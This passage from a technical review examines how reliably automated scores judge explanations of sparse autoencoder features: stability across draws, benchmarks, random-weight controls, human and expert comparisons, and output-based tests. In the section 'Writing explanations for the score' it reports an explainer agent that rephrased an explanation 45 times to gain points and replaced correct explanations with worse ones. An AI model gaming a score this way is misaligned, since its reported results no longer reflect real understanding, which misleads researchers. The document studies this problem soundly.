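Small differences in wording probably don't explain the variation in scores. For another feature, all five explanations described algebraic equations in nearly the same words, and the simulation scores still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that repeated explanations are similar therefore can't replace repeating the scoring.

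### Why the scores moved

Some of the instability in simulation seems to come from the experiment's setup. Pythia's average simulation score in the five draws was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With more than 150 features per draw, independent noise would move the average by only about 0.02. Apertus has entirely different features, but its averages followed almost the same sequence: 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Something about each draw probably affected all the features at once. The program may have used the same random seed for every feature, and so chosen texts from the same positions in each feature's list.

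Shifts like these also distort the ICC. Liljequist and colleagues warn that the version used here for draws is misleading when a whole round of measurements moves up or down. They recommend also reporting a version that ignores such shifts and measures only whether the features keep their relative positions. That version comes to roughly 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, calculated from the published averages and spreads and assuming the same features were in every draw. Simulation was still unreliable, but the shifts account for part of the problem.

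The simulation test may also have been unusually noisy. The paper describes a prediction for every token, but its published judge prompt calls for one number per text. If the researchers calculated each correlation over about 20 texts, as many as in their detection test, its standard error would be around 0.2. The results may therefore be weak evidence about OpenAI's original procedure, which uses hundreds of tokens.

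Detection was the most stable score overall, especially when the explainer changed. Its ICC across draws was low partly because the features' scores differed so little. With ten active and ten inactive texts, changing one answer moves the score by 0.05, which was also the typical spread between features. A feature could keep nearly the same score in every draw and still change rank because of a single answer.

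Fuzzing was unreliable under all four changes, even when only the wording was different. However, its average scores were only about 0.51 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues had found a median of about 0.76, and their fuzzing scores agreed with human ratings more closely than simulation or detection scores did. When nearly every feature scores close to chance, there are few real differences between features to reproduce. The unreliability may therefore be due more to this version of fuzzing than to the method in general.

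Differences between text collections are harder to interpret because some reflect real differences in how a feature behaves. One Pythia feature had an explanation about products and services on the Pile, which scored 0.81 on simulation. On Wikipedia, its explanation was about disclosures and directives and scored 0.44. The feature may do different things in different kinds of text. That is a less convincing reason for the instability between the Pile and C4, since both contain general web text.

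A score can also stay steady when the explanation changes. For one Apertus feature, the explainer described headings on the Pile, physical properties on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly language in code. Simulation scores stayed between 0.68 and 0.82 because the judge tested each explanation on the collection it was based on.

### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Researchers often want to select particular features, for example to steer a model's behavior or to study how it carries out a task. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore checked whether the same features came out on top each time. They divided the number of features that two top-ten lists share by the number of different features in the lists combined, then compared the result with the value expected by chance:

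lift = (features in both lists / features in either list) ÷ [k / (2N − k)]

Here k is the length of each list and N is the number of features tested. With 250 features and lists of ten, the lift is about 2.6 if the lists share one feature and 49 if they are identical.

Between draws, the lift for simulation was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, no better than picking ten features at random. For detection, it was 2.1 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus. When only the wording changed, the lift for detection on Pythia was 43, or nine shared features out of ten. When the explainer changed, it was only 2.6, or about one shared feature, despite the ICC of 0.75. Many features have tied detection scores, so small changes can determine which of them make the top ten.

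Average scores vary much less than individual scores because errors in different directions cancel. The average detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws. An average can be precise enough to compare two autoencoders even when individual scores are too noisy to choose between two features.

The researchers also compared three types of autoencoder: standard, BatchTopK (which keeps only the largest activations across a batch of tokens) and Matryoshka (which learns nested sets of features, from general to specific). They estimated how much of the variation came from the type of autoencoder and how much from each of the four changes to the test. The type accounted for 3% or less in every case except detection on Apertus, where it was 15%. Random draws accounted for about half of the variation in simulation. The text collection accounted for 60% of the variation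 in detection on Pythia and 46% on Apertus.

These percentages depend on which alternatives the researchers compared. Moving from Wikipedia to computer code is a large change, while the three autoencoders may be similar in quality. The estimates are also approximate, because the researchers did not test every combination of choices. But they show that a difference between two papers' scores could easily come from the tests. On Pythia, the largest gap between types in average simulation score was 0.15, far less than the 0.65 between the highest and lowest draws.

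### What a benchmark can distinguish

A benchmark removes some of this variation by fixing the procedure. *SAEBench* picks 1,000 non-dead features at random and runs the subject model on two million tokens of the Pile, divided into texts of 128 tokens. GPT-4o mini explains each feature and then classifies its 14 test texts. The score is the average accuracy over all the features. The test takes about nine minutes per autoencoder on one consumer graphics card.

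Scores generally rose as autoencoders got larger, and features were clearly easier to explain than neurons. Differences between autoencoder types were much less clear. The *SAEBench* project page reports that several newer designs are often hard to tell apart on its measures, and the paper notes that earlier studies using automated interpretability had the same difficulty.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran the test five times on one autoencoder with about 65,000 features. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. When a researcher tests two autoencoders once each, the smallest difference that is unlikely to be due to chance is

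2.78 × √2 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

The √2 accounts for variation in both scores, and the factor of 2.78 accounts for estimating the standard deviation from only five runs. A smaller autoencoder for the same layer, with about 16,000 features, averaged 0.820. The gap of 0.019 is just large enough to treat as more than run-to-run variation.

Chanin also tested the smaller autoencoder against a version with random weights and about the same number of active features per token. On a shortened form of the test, the trained version scored 0.790 and the random one 0.694. The smallest reliable difference is about a sixth of that gap.

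Rerunning the test on the same autoencoder doesn't capture the variation that comes from training. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoder designs from three random starting points each and evaluated them repeatedly during training. The differences between designs could be confidently distinguished from chance on only seven of 34 measures, and the automated interpretability score was not among them. A researcher who trains one autoencoder of each of two designs and finds a gap of 0.02 may have shown that those two autoencoders differ, but would need to train each design several times to show that one design is better.

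### Checking stability before comparing scores

Van der Ben and colleagues propose checking stability before interpreting a difference in scores. The check changes one part of the test, by default the random draw, and repeats the scoring several times. An ICC below 0.5 is a warning that the scores are unreliable, and a lift below 2 that the list of top features may not be repeatable. They also ask researchers to report the text collection, how they sampled examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

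The threshold for lift is lenient. With 250 features, two top-ten lists pass if they share a single feature. Reporting the average score for each draw would also reveal shifts that affect all features together.

The study leaves some sources of instability untested. It covers one layer of each subject model and between 100 and 267 features per condition, and it never changes the judge. *C²R* rescored its explanations with GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the autoencoder. This is fairly reassuring, although two judges from the same company may share some of the same mistakes.

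When scores are unstable but not pure noise, averaging over several draws makes them more reliable:

reliability of the average = k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

For detection on Pythia, the ICC across draws was 0.18. Averaging five draws raises the reliability to 0.52, and reaching 0.75 takes 14 draws. On Apertus, where the ICC was 0.07, reaching 0.75 would take about 40. Because each draw produces a new explanation, the average describes how well the explainer can explain a feature. To judge a single explanation, a researcher would keep its wording fixed and test it on more texts.

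## Whether the score measures the explanation at all

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure something other than the quality of the explanation. The judge might answer correctly without the explanation, or an accurate explanation might describe a feature that the subject model never uses. Researchers check for such problems with controls, in which they spoil one part of the procedure, such as the explanation or the subject model, and see whether the score falls. They also compare the scores with human ratings and with the scores of human-written explanations.

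### Another feature's explanation

The simplest control gives the judge an explanation that belongs to some other feature. If the score depends on the explanation, it should drop to the level of guessing. Paulo and colleagues ran this control on three of their tests. The table shows the median score, followed by the range that contains the middle half of the scores:

| Explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
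|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own | 0.76 (0.67 to 0.86) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | 0.68 (0.57 to 0.80) |
| Randomly assigned | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.58) | 0.51 (0.44 to 0.57) |

All three tests pass. Simulation passes too, since the scores in Chen's comparison of simulators fell to about 0.02 or less after a swap.

The ranges are less reassuring for anyone interested in a single feature. If wrong explanations had no connection to the test texts, the middle half of their detection scores would fall between about 0.48 and 0.52 by chance, given 200 texts per feature. The actual range is about three times as wide, so some wrong explanations must sort the texts better or worse than chance. For example, an explanation about computer code might do fairly well on a feature for software manuals. A quarter of the wrong explanations scored at least 0.58 on detection, so a score of 0.6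 is weak evidence that an explanation belongs to its feature.

A random swap is also an easy control to pass, because the borrowed explanation is usually about something unrelated. Li and colleagues made the control harder by borrowing the explanation of the most similar feature in their training set. These explanations still achieved about three quarters of the best explainer's simulation score.

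### No explanation

A judge should also do much worse without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that judges often don't do much worse without one when the explanations are of a model's decisions. They studied text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. The judge received information about how the classifier works, then predicted the classifier's answers on new texts.

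The classifier had answered half of the test texts wrongly, so a judge that always gave the true answer would match it only 50% of the time. Yet on several datasets, a judge that saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes matched it more than 70% of the time. Even if that judge matched all of the classifier's correct answers, it must also have matched a share e of the mistakes, where

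½ × 1 + ½ × e = 0.7

This gives e = 0.4, so the judge reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. The same texts are probably hard for both models.

Explanations slightly improved the predictions of three judges but did not help the fourth, Llama 3.1 8b. Their content often seemed to matter little. On a set of three medical occupations, one method described the class "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", yet both methods scored 0.712. Explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the judge's own knowledge was less useful.

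Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" stops the judge from relying on general knowledge, but it also lets an explanation score well by revealing which class each label stands for. Poché and colleagues tried an explanation that did only this. It contained no information about how the classifier works, yet it outscored every other concept-based method they tested.

They do not conclude that the judges ignored the explanations. The judges were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. Larger models might make better use of an explanation.

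The first problem applies only weakly to single features. A judge can guess that a biography mentioning root canals belongs to a dentist, but it can't similarly guess which texts activate feature 13746. The results with swapped explanations confirm this, because a judge that could guess the answers would have scored well above 0.51. The remaining risk is that the format of a test reveals the answers, as the number of marked tokens could have done in Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs.

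An explanation that names the tokens on which a feature is active can let a judge predict the activations almost perfectly, yet it may reveal nothing about what the subject model has learned. Experiments with random networks show how common this can be.

### Subject models with random weights

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so its features should score badly if a high score means that researchers have found something a model learned.

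Anthropic ran this control in 2023 by training a sparse autoencoder on a copy of its one-layer model with the weights shuffled. Many of the features were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable kinds of text, such as code, and the researchers could not find sensible explanations for them. They concluded that training gives a model a richer structure than the text alone provides. Automated scores also separated the trained model from the shuffled one.

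The separation was much less clear when Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the control on larger models, as they report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomized them in three ways:

- They replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals.
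- They did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model.
- They used the model as it was before any training.

Llama 3.1 70b explained 100 features from each autoencoder and judged the explanations. The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. The two versions' scores were further apart for the smallest model, which may be why Anthropic's one-layer model passed.

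In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. The scores fell nearly to chance, so the test can give low scores to features that have no pattern at all.

One possible reason for the high scores is that text is already sparse, since any one word or concept is missing from most passages. Suppose the numbers entering a layer are x = Dz + noise. Here z is a long list of concepts, nearly all of them zero, and each column of D is the direction for one concept. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

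Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The same few concepts are still active and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder can still find them even though the matrix is untrained. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in small experiments, random networks with such steps seemed to preserve or even strengthen this structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

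The trained model's features were very different from those of the untrained and randomized models. In the untrained Pythia model, one feature's top examples all contained the word "trainers", in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. In a randomized model, another feature was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. Both features respond to a token's spelling regardless of its meaning. A feature from the trained model was active on "Development" in several texts about economic development.

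Heap and colleagues measured this difference with entropy. If p is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on each distinct token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A feature that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but it did not rise in the random models. Some features in the trained models had both high entropy and high scores, meaning they were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. In the random models, scores tended to fall as entropy rose.

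Participants in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, gave much the same explanation. One pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to explain, because the judge only has to look for the token, and gave an example of a feature that would not appear in a random model, one that tracks position in a text. Another expected features from random models to be much worse and blamed the evaluation methods for the similar scores.

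These replies fit the entropy results. If a feature is active only on "trainers", "the word 'trainers'" is a correct explanation and deserves its high score, whether or not the model has been trained. The control therefore shows that a high average score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned, not that scores fail to measure explanations. Heap and colleagues make only the narrower claim, and say that autoencoders may still capture information from trained models that random models lack.

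### Autoencoders with random parts

The opposite control keeps the language model trained and randomizes the autoencoder. When Paulo and colleagues randomized a whole autoencoder, its median score was 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. The trained autoencoder's medians were much higher, at 0.76 and 0.74, so the scores do distinguish it from an autoencoder that has learned nothing.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized only one part of the autoencoder at a time, either the encoder, which decides when each feature is active, or the decoder, which holds the features' directions. In one version, they let the decoder train but kept every direction close to its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). GPT-4o mini explained 200 features and judged them on 50 active and 50 inactive texts each. The average accuracy was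 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder.

Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that a high score does not show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. But the restriction was looser than it sounds. If u is the starting direction and w is any direction at right angles to it, the decoder could still learn

v = 0.8u + 0.6w

This has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with w. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space used here typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so each direction could move a long way toward something useful. More importantly, the encoder trained as usual. An explanation describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, so high scores are unsurprising in this version.

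Freezing the encoder is a stricter control for explanations, because the pattern of activity then comes from random directions and training can adjust only the threshold. About 30% of these features scored above 0.7, much worse than the normal autoencoder, whose average score was 0.90. Still, a notable share of the random directions had a recognizable pattern, as random combinations of neurons did in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT.

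Korznikov and colleagues ran the explanation test only once, so the gap of 0.02 has no margin of error. They repeated other measures with three random seeds, and the normal autoencoders were significantly better at reproducing the model's state in all 30 comparisons, at isolating known concepts in 21, and at changing facts in the model's output in 20. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

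### Agreement with human ratings

If scores measure how good an explanation is, they should agree with readers' opinions of it. In Paulo and colleagues' study, raters compared each explanation with at least five texts and chose one of four options, ranging from "not related to the text" to a statement that it describes the activation of the tokens. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, but only 0.34 with surprisal.

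With only 81 explanations, the order of the best three tests is uncertain. The margin of error runs from about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.44 to 0.72 for simulation. The rating scale also seems better suited to finding missed activations than false positives. A rater who sees the explanation "the word 'stop'" next to several texts containing "don't stop" could reasonably give it top marks each time, even though it is too broad.

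In 2023, OpenAI found that people tended to prefer higher-scoring explanations. This suggests that GPT-4 did not write explanations in a private code that it could interpret as the simulator but people would misunderstand. But preferring an explanation does not show that it is true. People who look mainly at a neuron's strongest activations may prefer the same clear but overly broad explanation that scores well with the simulator.

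Later results are also evidence against a private code. Van der Ben and colleagues found that paraphrasing an explanation hardly changed its simulation or detection score. Paulo and Belrose found that people were usually better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at picking out the odd text in their intruder test, and took this as a sign that language models are not relying on convoluted patterns that people cannot see.

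### Explanations written by experts

In a 2026 study, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that explanations by experts who had studied a feature closely scored lower than automated ones, when they should score at least as well.

They started by reading the explanations that Delphi, the software for Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, had written for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 2b autoencoder. By their own criteria, 19 of the 50 failed:

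- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven missed that the feature was an output feature, which is better described by what it makes the model say than by the texts that activate it.
- Two were factually wrong. One described "short substrings" when the feature was active on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long, including one that took 89 words to describe a pattern that the researchers put in 14.

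They then built an AI agent to avoid these mistakes. It could write its own test sentences, look at weak activations, try to disprove its hypotheses and change a feature's activation to see how the model's output changed. They also asked interpretability researchers to write explanations using Neuronpedia's tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and judged all three sets. The average scores on 27 features were:

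| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The study's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the first figure is a detection score and the other two are averages of all three tests. The experts were 27 points behind Delphi on detection, 16 points behind on the overall average, and less than two points behind on embedding.

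Parkhamchuk and Payne think the judge penalizes careful wording. The experts qualified their explanations to cover edge cases and weak activations, and these qualifications may have confused the judge. In one strong example, Delphi's explanation of a feature was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's explanation also included "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%.

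Assume that half of the test texts activated the feature. Delphi's score then means that at least 95% of the activating texts fit "so far", and those texts also fit the expert's explanation. A judge that applied the expert's explanation flawlessly would mispredict 41% of all texts only if about three quarters of the inactive texts contained "thus far" or "to date". That is implausible for ordinary text, so most of the errors must have come from the judge. It may have counted a text as a match only if it contained all of the phrases.

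Alternatively, the experts' explanations may in fact predict activations less well. One, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it was accurate when they tested it by hand, but a score that low means the judge consistently preferred the wrong texts. If a capable judge applies an explanation backwards, the explanation may be at fault. The experts also wrote to meet the study's criteria for a good explanation, which included describing effects on the model's output, and some of that information does not help predict activations.

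Human explanations do not always score this badly. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations by Llama 3.1 70b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as human ones, and in Choi and colleagues' comparison, human explanations scored only slightly lower. The large gap here probably comes at least partly from how these experts wrote their explanations or how Claude Haiku applied them. Having people or a stronger model apply the same 27 explanations would help show which.

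Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the features themselves may limit the scores, because many may have no accurate one-sentence explanation. Each feature's best explanation scored 91.6% on average for features active mostly on one token, but 76.7% for those spread most widely over different tokens. The researchers call their evidence for such a limit weak, and it is hard to separate from the judge's difficulty with complex explanations.

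### Writing explanations for the score

An explainer that optimizes for a score can raise the score without understanding the feature any better. The agent in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study could score its own explanations as it worked. On one feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its explanation 45 times, trying to gain two points, without investigating further. In several other runs, it found a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one.

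A gain of two points can easily be noise. If an explanation's true accuracy is 73% and each wording is tested on 100 new texts, the standard error is about 4.4 points. The best of 45 equally good wordings would then score about 10 points above average by chance. Scoring the final explanation on fresh texts corrects for this, but it does not help if the judge consistently scores a certain style higher.

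The judge's scores in this study seemed to depend on the style of the explanation. As the researchers revised the agent's instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's, because those scored well. The agent seldom used its tool for changing a feature's activation, since what it learned that way did not raise detection or fuzzing scores. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one scored higher than both the agent and Delphi.

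### Testing features without explanations

Paulo and Belrose proposed in 2025 to leave the written explanation out of the evaluation. They argue that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can sum it up in a sentence, as long as a person who has seen some texts that activate it can tell which other texts do. Leaving out the explanation also removes arbitrary choices, such as how many examples the explainer sees and how long its answer should be.

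Their intruder test applies this definition. In the final version of the study, people found the intruder 64% of the time across 105 features, compared with 20% for guessing. They were right more than 80% of the time on a third of the features and less than 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, higher than any correlation in Paulo and colleagues' rating study, although the people and models in that study did different tasks. The human participants were the researchers themselves, and two of them agreed with each other at 0.87 on a smaller set of 40 features.

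The test can also show whether a feature's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. In a variation, all five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different part of the activation range. If the feature only marked whether one concept was present, the judge would have to guess. Llama 3.1 70b picked the intruder 51% of the time when it came from the weakest tenth of activations and the other four texts from the strongest, but only about 13% of the time when the intruder was strong and the others weak. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features cannot be both simple on/off signals and limited to a single meaning. This is one reason a short explanation may fit only part of a feature's activity.

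For large numbers of features, they suggest their cheaper embedding test, which uses activating texts in place of an explanation. For a new text q, it calculates

closeness = average similarity of q to activating texts − average similarity of q to inactive texts

A new text that activates the feature should have higher closeness than one that does not. After fine-tuning, the small embedding model's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human intruder scores, about the same as a large language model's (0.75).

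Neither method can replace explanation scores for checking whether a particular label is correct, and neither solves the problem of random networks. Given four texts with "trainers" marked and a fifth with some other word marked, almost anyone could find the intruder, even if the feature came from an untrained model.

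## Whether an explanation predicts a feature's effects on the model's output

A language model can encode information that it never uses. Suppose a neuron is active on every year in a text and on nothing else. If a researcher set all the neuron's outgoing connections to zero, its activations would stay the same, because they depend only on earlier parts of the model. The neuron could no longer affect the output, but the explanation "years" would still get a perfect simulation score and the same detection and fuzzing scores as before.

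Even when the model uses a neuron, the neuron's activations don't show what the model uses it for. Bills and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023 with the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The model could use it to predict that the next word needs a capital letter or to help count sentences, and "periods" explains its activations equally well in both cases. This matters most to people who want to change a model's behavior, because they need to know what changing the neuron will do.

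### Putting simulated activations back into the model

OpenAI's most direct test in 2023 was ablation scoring. The researchers ran the subject model three times on each text. The first run was normal. In the second, they replaced one neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions, and in the third, they replaced them with the neuron's average activation. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

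ablation score = 1 − (average JSD between second and first runs) / (average JSD between third and first runs)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. If P and Q are the probabilities from two runs and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The change in output is zero if the two runs make identical predictions. Suppose replacing the neuron's activations with their average changes the output by 0.020, and replacing them with the simulated activations changes it by 0.005. The ablation score is then 1 − 0.005/0.020, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 means they work no better than the average.

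Unlike correlation, this score penalizes a wrong prediction only if the error affects the model's output. But it does not test whether the explanation describes the neuron's effect. A simulator given only the explanation "periods" could reproduce the activations of the neuron in OpenAI's example perfectly and score 1, whether the neuron is involved in capitalization or in counting. The score is also unstable for neurons with little influence on the output, because both divergences are close to zero.

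*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) describes a much harder test, in which a language model simulated a whole layer of sparsely active neurons from their explanations. The subject model's prediction error rose about as much as if the researchers had replaced the layer's output with zeros. They got similar results with sparse autoencoder features and concluded that explanations would need to be more detailed.

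One reason may be that small errors add up. If a layer has 10,000 units and 50 are active on a token, a simulator that wrongly activates 1% of the others adds about 100 false activations, twice the number of real ones. Explanations that seem good individually can therefore fail to describe the layer as a whole.

### Swapping in a value from another text

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests more directly whether a model uses a neuron in the way the neuron's explanation implies. Huang and colleagues illustrate their method, the interchange intervention, with a neuron explained as "years". The model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers also run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They then repeat the first run, replacing only the neuron's activation with the recorded one.

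If the model relies on this neuron for the year, its answer should change to 2001. With b for the first text, s for the second and a for the neuron, the condition is

answer(b, with a set to its value on s) = answer(s)

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of text pairs for which this is true.

Huang and colleagues audited OpenAI's explanations for six common concepts, which covered about 80,000 neurons. They wrote two tasks for each concept, such as converting miles to kilometers for numbers and naming a country's capital for locations. Each task had 256 pairs of texts. GPT-2 XL made no mistakes on any of the tasks, so a failed swap would not mean that the model didn't know the answer.

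The researchers swapped groups of neurons as well as single ones, from 1% of a layer to the whole layer. They compared three ways of choosing the group:

- neurons whose explanations named the concept, starting with the highest simulation scores
- neurons whose activations were high on the concept's tokens in the test texts and low on other tokens
- random neurons.

On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by their explanations worked about as well as editing neurons chosen at random. The only exception was numbers, where the explanations did better than random selection but far worse than choosing neurons by activation.

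The second method's success shows that activations can help find neurons the model uses. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. Much of the problem may therefore lie in the explanations, which also had low precision and recall in the same audit. The comparison favors the second method, though, because that method used the test texts to choose the neurons.

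Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer as predicted. Single neurons could still contribute to the answer. Suppose 200 neurons share the information about the year, and each adds 0.05 to the model's preference for 2024 over 2001, for a total of 10. Swapping one neuron changes its contribution from +0.05 to −0.05, which lowers the total to 9.9. The answer changes only when researchers swap more than 100 neurons. A test that counts only changed answers would score each neuron zero, even though together they determine the answer.

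The results also depend on the task. If two neurons have the explanation "numbers", one may detect numbers while the other compares them. A neuron that fails on unit conversion might matter for a task nobody tried. Huang and colleagues argue that success on one task is strong evidence for an explanation, while each failure makes it less credible without disproving it.

### Predicting which tokens a feature promotes

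Bricken and colleagues (2023) also tested whether explanations based on activations predict a feature's effects on the model's output. A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. The model they studied had only one layer, so they could calculate from its weights which logits each feature raises most.

Claude received a feature's explanation and a token, and had to say whether the feature promotes that token. Half the tokens were the ones the feature promotes most strongly, and the other half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations therefore contained some information about effects on the model's output, and much more for features than for neurons.

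Evidence about a feature's effects on the output also helps with the problem that features from models with random weights can get high scores. An autoencoder learns from activations alone, without information about what the model does with them later, so Bricken and colleagues argue that if a feature's effects make sense, the model must be the reason. A feature for "trainers" in an untrained model may be easy to explain, but there is no reason for it to promote related words.

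Looking at a feature's effects can also show that an apparent error isn't one. One of Anthropic's features is active on DNA sequences, such as long strings of A, T, C and G, and on the punctuation that introduces the sequence in "5'-TCT". Its activity on the punctuation helps the model predict the DNA that follows. When the researchers turned the feature off, the model got worse at predicting those letters. If the explanation is just "DNA sequences", this activity looks like a mistake, because the punctuation isn't DNA.

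The calculation is less informative for larger models, where many later layers can change a feature's effect before it reaches the output. The test was also fairly easy, because Claude only had to distinguish strongly promoted tokens from random ones.

### Output features and intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues give an example of an output feature, the kind that is easier to describe by its effects than by its inputs. The feature, in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9b, makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It is active where such a word is likely to come next, but those places have no obvious pattern in common, and its ordinary explanation scored only 0.6 on detection. One word is enough to describe the feature's effect, but to describe its inputs accurately, an explainer would have to work out how the model predicts that a word about reputation is coming.

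Parkhamchuk and Payne point out in *Automating interpretability with agents* that an explainer can recognize an output feature only if it sees which tokens the feature promotes. Delphi does not use those tokens, and describing them does not raise an explanation's detection score.

Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring for explanations of this kind. They first let the subject model continue a prompt normally, then let it continue the same prompt while they artificially increase the feature's activation. A judge reads both continuations, and the score measures how much more probable the explanation becomes after the second one:

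intervention score = average of [log P(explanation | text with intervention) − log P(explanation | normal text)]

Suppose the judge assigns the explanation "reputation" a probability of 0.001 after the normal text and 0.02 after the altered text. The explanation is 20 times as probable after the altered text, so this prompt contributes ln 20, or about 3.0. The surprisal test reverses this and measures how much an explanation raises the probability of a text.

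The researchers used 30 prompts per feature for scoring, and the model wrote up to eight tokens each time. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8b, used ten other prompts. It received the next tokens that became more likely under the intervention and summarized them in a short phrase.

The strength of the intervention has to be the same for every feature. If researchers increase an activation enough, the model may repeat the same word over and over, whatever the prompt. That effect would be very easy to describe, even if the direction was random and the model never used it. So one feature could score higher than another just because researchers increased its activation more.

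Paulo and colleagues define strength by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities. With p for the normal probability of each token and p′ for its probability under the intervention, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the prompts:

strength = average of Σ p log(p / p′)

The intervention on each feature was adjusted until its strength was within about 10% of a chosen value. Trained features scored higher than features from a random autoencoder, especially when the intervention was strong. Trained features also scored higher with their own explanations than with other features' explanations.

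In layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features that were harder to explain by their inputs were, on average, a little easier to explain by their effects. Early layers and layer 41 showed little correlation.

Each feature had two explanations, one based on its inputs and scored by fuzzing, and one based on its effects and scored by intervention. The correlation therefore shows which features are easy to describe in each way, and doesn't establish that explanations with high fuzzing scores are bad at predicting effects. To find out whether an explanation of inputs also predicts effects, researchers have to score the same explanation with both methods.

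### Descriptions based on effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested descriptions of thousands of neurons and features. In their input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to its description and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five.

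In the output test, the subject model wrote 12 short texts while the researchers amplified the unit, and 12 more while they amplified each of two random units. A judge had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers set the strength of the interventions by KL divergence, as Paulo and colleagues had.

They compared the usual descriptions, based on the most strongly activating texts, with two kinds based on effects. The first, vocabulary projection, calculates which tokens a unit's direction v would promote if it went straight to the model's last step:

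token scores = W × LayerNorm(v)

W is the matrix that turns the model's final state into logits, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before. This takes a single matrix multiplication and no texts at all. The second, token change, amplifies the unit on 32 random prompts and records which logits change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turned the list of tokens into a description. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the output test:

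| Description based on | Gemma 2 2b features | Llama 3.1 8b features | Llama 3.1 8b Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6, 49.2 | 30.3, 71.8 | 85.6, 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1, 56.5 | 18.2, 64.2 | 71.2, 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7, 54.9 | 21.4, 72.0 | 74.0, 43.8 |
| All three sources | 66.6, 64.9 | 36.0, 71.2 | 86.2, 41.8 |

Descriptions based on activating texts always did better than the other two kinds on the input test. They usually did worse on the output test, except for the Llama features, where they beat vocabulary projection and matched token change. For the Gemma features, giving the explainer all three sources improved both results.

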